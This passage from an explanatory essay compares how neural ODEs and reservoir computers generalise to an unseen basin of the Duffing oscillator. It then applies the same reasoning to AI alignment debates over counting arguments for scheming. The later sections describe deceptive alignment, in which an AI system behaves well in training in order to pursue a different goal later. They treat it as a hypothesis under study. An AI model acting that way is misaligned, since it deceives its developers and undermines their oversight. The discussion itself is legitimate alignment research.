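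The trained models often sent every starting point to the attractor in their training data. This failure differs from the one in the proof, where a small patch leaves the second valley in place and adds a false resting point beside it.

A neural ODE that sends every starting point to the seen valley cannot fit the whole seen basin perfectly. If it matched the true equations everywhere in that basin, by continuity it would also match them on the boundary. Trajectories of a smooth differential equation cannot cross, so a ball that started in the unseen basin could not pass through the boundary to the seen valley, though it might still end up in the wrong place within the unseen basin.

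Such a model must therefore also be wrong somewhere in the seen basin, perhaps near the boundary, where four trajectories may provide little data. (The argument doesn't strictly apply to the other two types, which move in discrete steps and can jump over the boundary.) The learnability distribution here depends heavily on whether a "fit" means a small error on a few trajectories or an exact match throughout the basin.

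### Bias before training

Göring and colleagues examined the random starting weights as one possible source of the failures. They followed untrained recurrent networks from many initial states until the trajectories settled, and measured the Shannon entropy of the endpoints. The entropy is zero if every trajectory ends at the same point and ln 2 (about 0.69) if half end at each of two points.

At the weight scale most common in this field, the entropy was zero for every network, so each had a single equilibrium. Göring and colleagues interpret this as a simplicity bias that hinders generalisation, because the true system has two attractors. Larger weights produced more varied behaviour, but they found networks with very large starting weights almost impossible to train.

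Whether a preference that comes from the starting weights counts as part of the implicit bias term depends on the reference distribution. If all parameter settings that fit the training data count equally, as in their definition, the preference belongs in p_bias. If we weight the settings by their probability at initialisation, the preference is already in the Bayesian posterior, and networks sampled at random from that posterior would show it too.

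The measurement also covers untrained networks. Very few of them would reproduce even one Duffing basin, and those few might have a second attractor far more often than the rest. The posterior depends on what share of those few have a second attractor, which the experiment did not measure.

A system with one attractor is also not obviously simpler than a system with two. Its endpoints have lower entropy, but the true equations, which produce both valleys, are short. A law that is accurate in the left valley but has no right valley may need a longer formula.

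### Why training leaves good solutions

In another experiment, Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that handled both basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from one basin. The statistical error on the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error on the training basin hardly changed. They saw the same pattern in two chaotic systems.

They also measured the curvature of the loss at five of these networks before retraining. With data from both basins, the loss curved upwards along about 172 of the 504 directions in parameter space, was flat along 182 and curved downwards along 150. With data from one basin, the numbers were 103, 311 and 90. The strongest downward curvature was about 200,000 times weaker than the strongest upward curvature. Removing one basin's data therefore mainly added flat directions, along which the parameters can drift without spoiling the fit.

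This explains how training can lose the second attractor, but not whether it does so more readily than random sampling would. If only a tiny part of the fitting set handles both basins, almost any movement through the set will leave that part, even without a preference for bad fits. The change in accuracy did reveal a bias when Peleg and Hein started SGD from random fits, because their starting networks, unlike the 20 here, were samples from the posterior.

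The small volume of the generalising regions may be part of the problem. Networks trained on both basins occupied narrower regions of parameter space than networks trained on one, as measured by the loss on a trajectory in both training sets. If the generalising regions are also few enough that their total volume is small, most random fits would fail too. The failures would then come from the learnability distribution itself, and avoiding them would require training to have a strong bias towards fits that generalise.

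None of these experiments sampled the learnability distribution independently. All the error curves come from trained models, so Göring and colleagues inferred p_bias instead of measuring it. Suppose 2% of training runs learned both valleys. If 20% of random fits also did, the average of p_bias over the good fits would be 0.1, and training would be less likely than random sampling to find a good fit. If only 0.02% of random fits did, the average would be 100, and training would strongly favour the good fits while still failing 98% of the time.

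The reservoir computers also failed, which makes it even harder to blame gradient descent, because they don't use it. Linear regression computes their readout in one step, so their failure must come from the random reservoir, the regression, the training data or the way the test was run.

### Reservoir computers that find the unseen valley

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) later got the opposite result on the same Duffing system in *Learning Beyond Experience*. They trained reservoir computers with 75 units on ten trajectories from the left basin. The models reproduced the right-hand attractor as a resting point and correctly predicted where most starting points lead, even when given only position, not velocity. Most errors were near the boundary between the basins.

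The result depended on where the training trajectories began. Norton and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities from a square around the origin and kept only those in the left basin. When the square extended at least about 7 units in each direction, training on the left basin alone worked as well as training on both. When it extended only 4 units, the models lacked the right-hand attractor and had a false one near x = 1.1. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range did not fix this.

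The geometry of the basins may explain this. A ball that starts far out with a lot of energy can roll through both valleys before it settles in the left one, so a trajectory from the left basin can provide data on both sides of the track. The test trajectories still start in an unseen basin, but the model has seen much of the motion around it.

Norton and colleagues also tested a magnetic pendulum that comes to rest above one of three magnets. They trained a reservoir of 2,500 units on 100 trajectories from one basin, the set of starting points that lead to one magnet. The reservoir predicted the right magnet in 67% of cases, while guessing the nearest magnet was right in 47%. It replaced one of the two unseen resting points with a small cycle. It was less accurate in the unseen basins, so it had not simply copied the seen basin by symmetry.

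They suggest that the regression may favour simple solutions, because it picks the smallest readout weights when many readouts fit. That explanation does not apply directly to their Duffing experiment, which had far more data points to fit (4,960) than weights per output (75). However, the regression included a small penalty on large weights, which can still matter if many units carry nearly the same signal. They leave a proper explanation to future work.

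For a fixed reservoir, regression with such a penalty gives the mean of the Bayesian posterior over readouts if the prior and noise are Gaussian. The study therefore shows that an average over fits can find the unseen valley. It does not show that a typical random fit would, and it did not test networks trained by gradient descent.

Several differences could explain why the reservoir computers of Göring and colleagues failed. They had 500 units, were trained on four trajectories with no penalty on the weights, and began each forecast from a single observation. Norton and colleagues supplied ten observations, which gave the reservoir time to adjust to the new state. At least for this type of model, success outside the training basin depends on details of the set-up that are left out of the theorem about infinitely many wrong fits.

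### Counting the goals that fit

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, faces a similar problem because two systems could behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. The most discussed case is scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another goal later.

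In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a deceptively aligned system from one that has the intended goal. Which one training produces must therefore depend on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training favour some fits over others. Hubinger's example is a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. Either colour or shape would separate the training classes perfectly, but testing with the colours swapped shows that the network learned colour.

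Counting arguments are a way to judge which systems are more likely without knowing much about this bias. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this to scheming. A system without ulterior motives needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would behave well for strategic reasons. There are more possible schemers in this sense, so other things equal, training should produce one.

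*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is known to be false. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples, and almost all of them get nearly every other sum wrong. If we predicted by counting functions, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise.

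The addition example refutes a counting argument that gives every function equal weight. Random sampling of parameters weights functions extremely unevenly. Defenders of counting arguments can reply that the count should be over programs or parameter settings, where a simple function may have far more implementations than a complicated one. The addition example doesn't refute a weighted count of this kind, but its defenders have to specify the weights.

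Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and one intended goal all lead to perfect behaviour in training. If a random network has each scheming goal with probability 10^(−9) and the intended goal with probability 10^(−5), the scheming goals have a total probability of 10^(−6), and the intended goal is ten times as likely as all of them together. If the intended goal has probability 10^(−7) instead, the scheming goals together are ten times as likely as the intended one. An implicit bias term could reverse either result. The result therefore depends on the probability of each goal and any implicit bias, as well as on the number of scheming goals.

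Belrose and Pope also object to counting goals at all. Counting them means treating each goal as a separate part that one could swap without changing the rest of the system. They think training more likely produces many context-dependent habits, which people then summarise as a goal. If so, there may be no well-defined set of goals to count.

Carlsmith also has a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning once made overfitting seem likely. That is a fair reason to avoid high confidence, but the success of ordinary networks on new examples from a familiar source is limited evidence about unfamiliar conditions. The Duffing networks, for example, did well throughout the conditions they had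 trained on and failed outside them.

The Duffing experiments don't support simple counting either. The same infinite family of wrong laws of motion exists whether one trains the models of Göring and colleagues or those of Norton and colleagues, and only the first usually failed. (A reservoir of 75 units may be unable to represent most of that family, which is itself a restriction that a count of all functions ignores.)

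Appeals to simplicity face a similar difficulty. Belrose and Pope expect the known biases of networks to make scheming less likely, because networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. But a schemer could have a very simple goal, since almost any goal could motivate scheming. Carlsmith warns against confusing the simplicity of the set of scheming goals with the simplicity of any one goal in it.

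Path dependence is how much the final system depends on the course of training, and Hubinger considers both high and low cases. If it is high, predicting the final system requires comparing the routes by which gradient descent could reach each kind of system, including how many changes each route needs and how much each change improves performance. If it is low, the prior is a better guide to which system training will produce. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of the match that Mingard and colleagues found between random sampling and gradient descent.

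That evidence is not enough for the argument, because low path dependence does not imply agreement with the posterior. In the two-weight classifier, gradient descent run to convergence reaches the same direction from every start, while posterior samples spread over the whole arc. Conversely, runs that sample the posterior perfectly can still produce systems that behave very differently, if the posterior probability is split between them.

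The comparison by Mingard and colleagues used only small test sets from the same source as the training data. A network with the intended goal and a scheming network could give identical answers on every item in such a test set, and they would then count as the same function.
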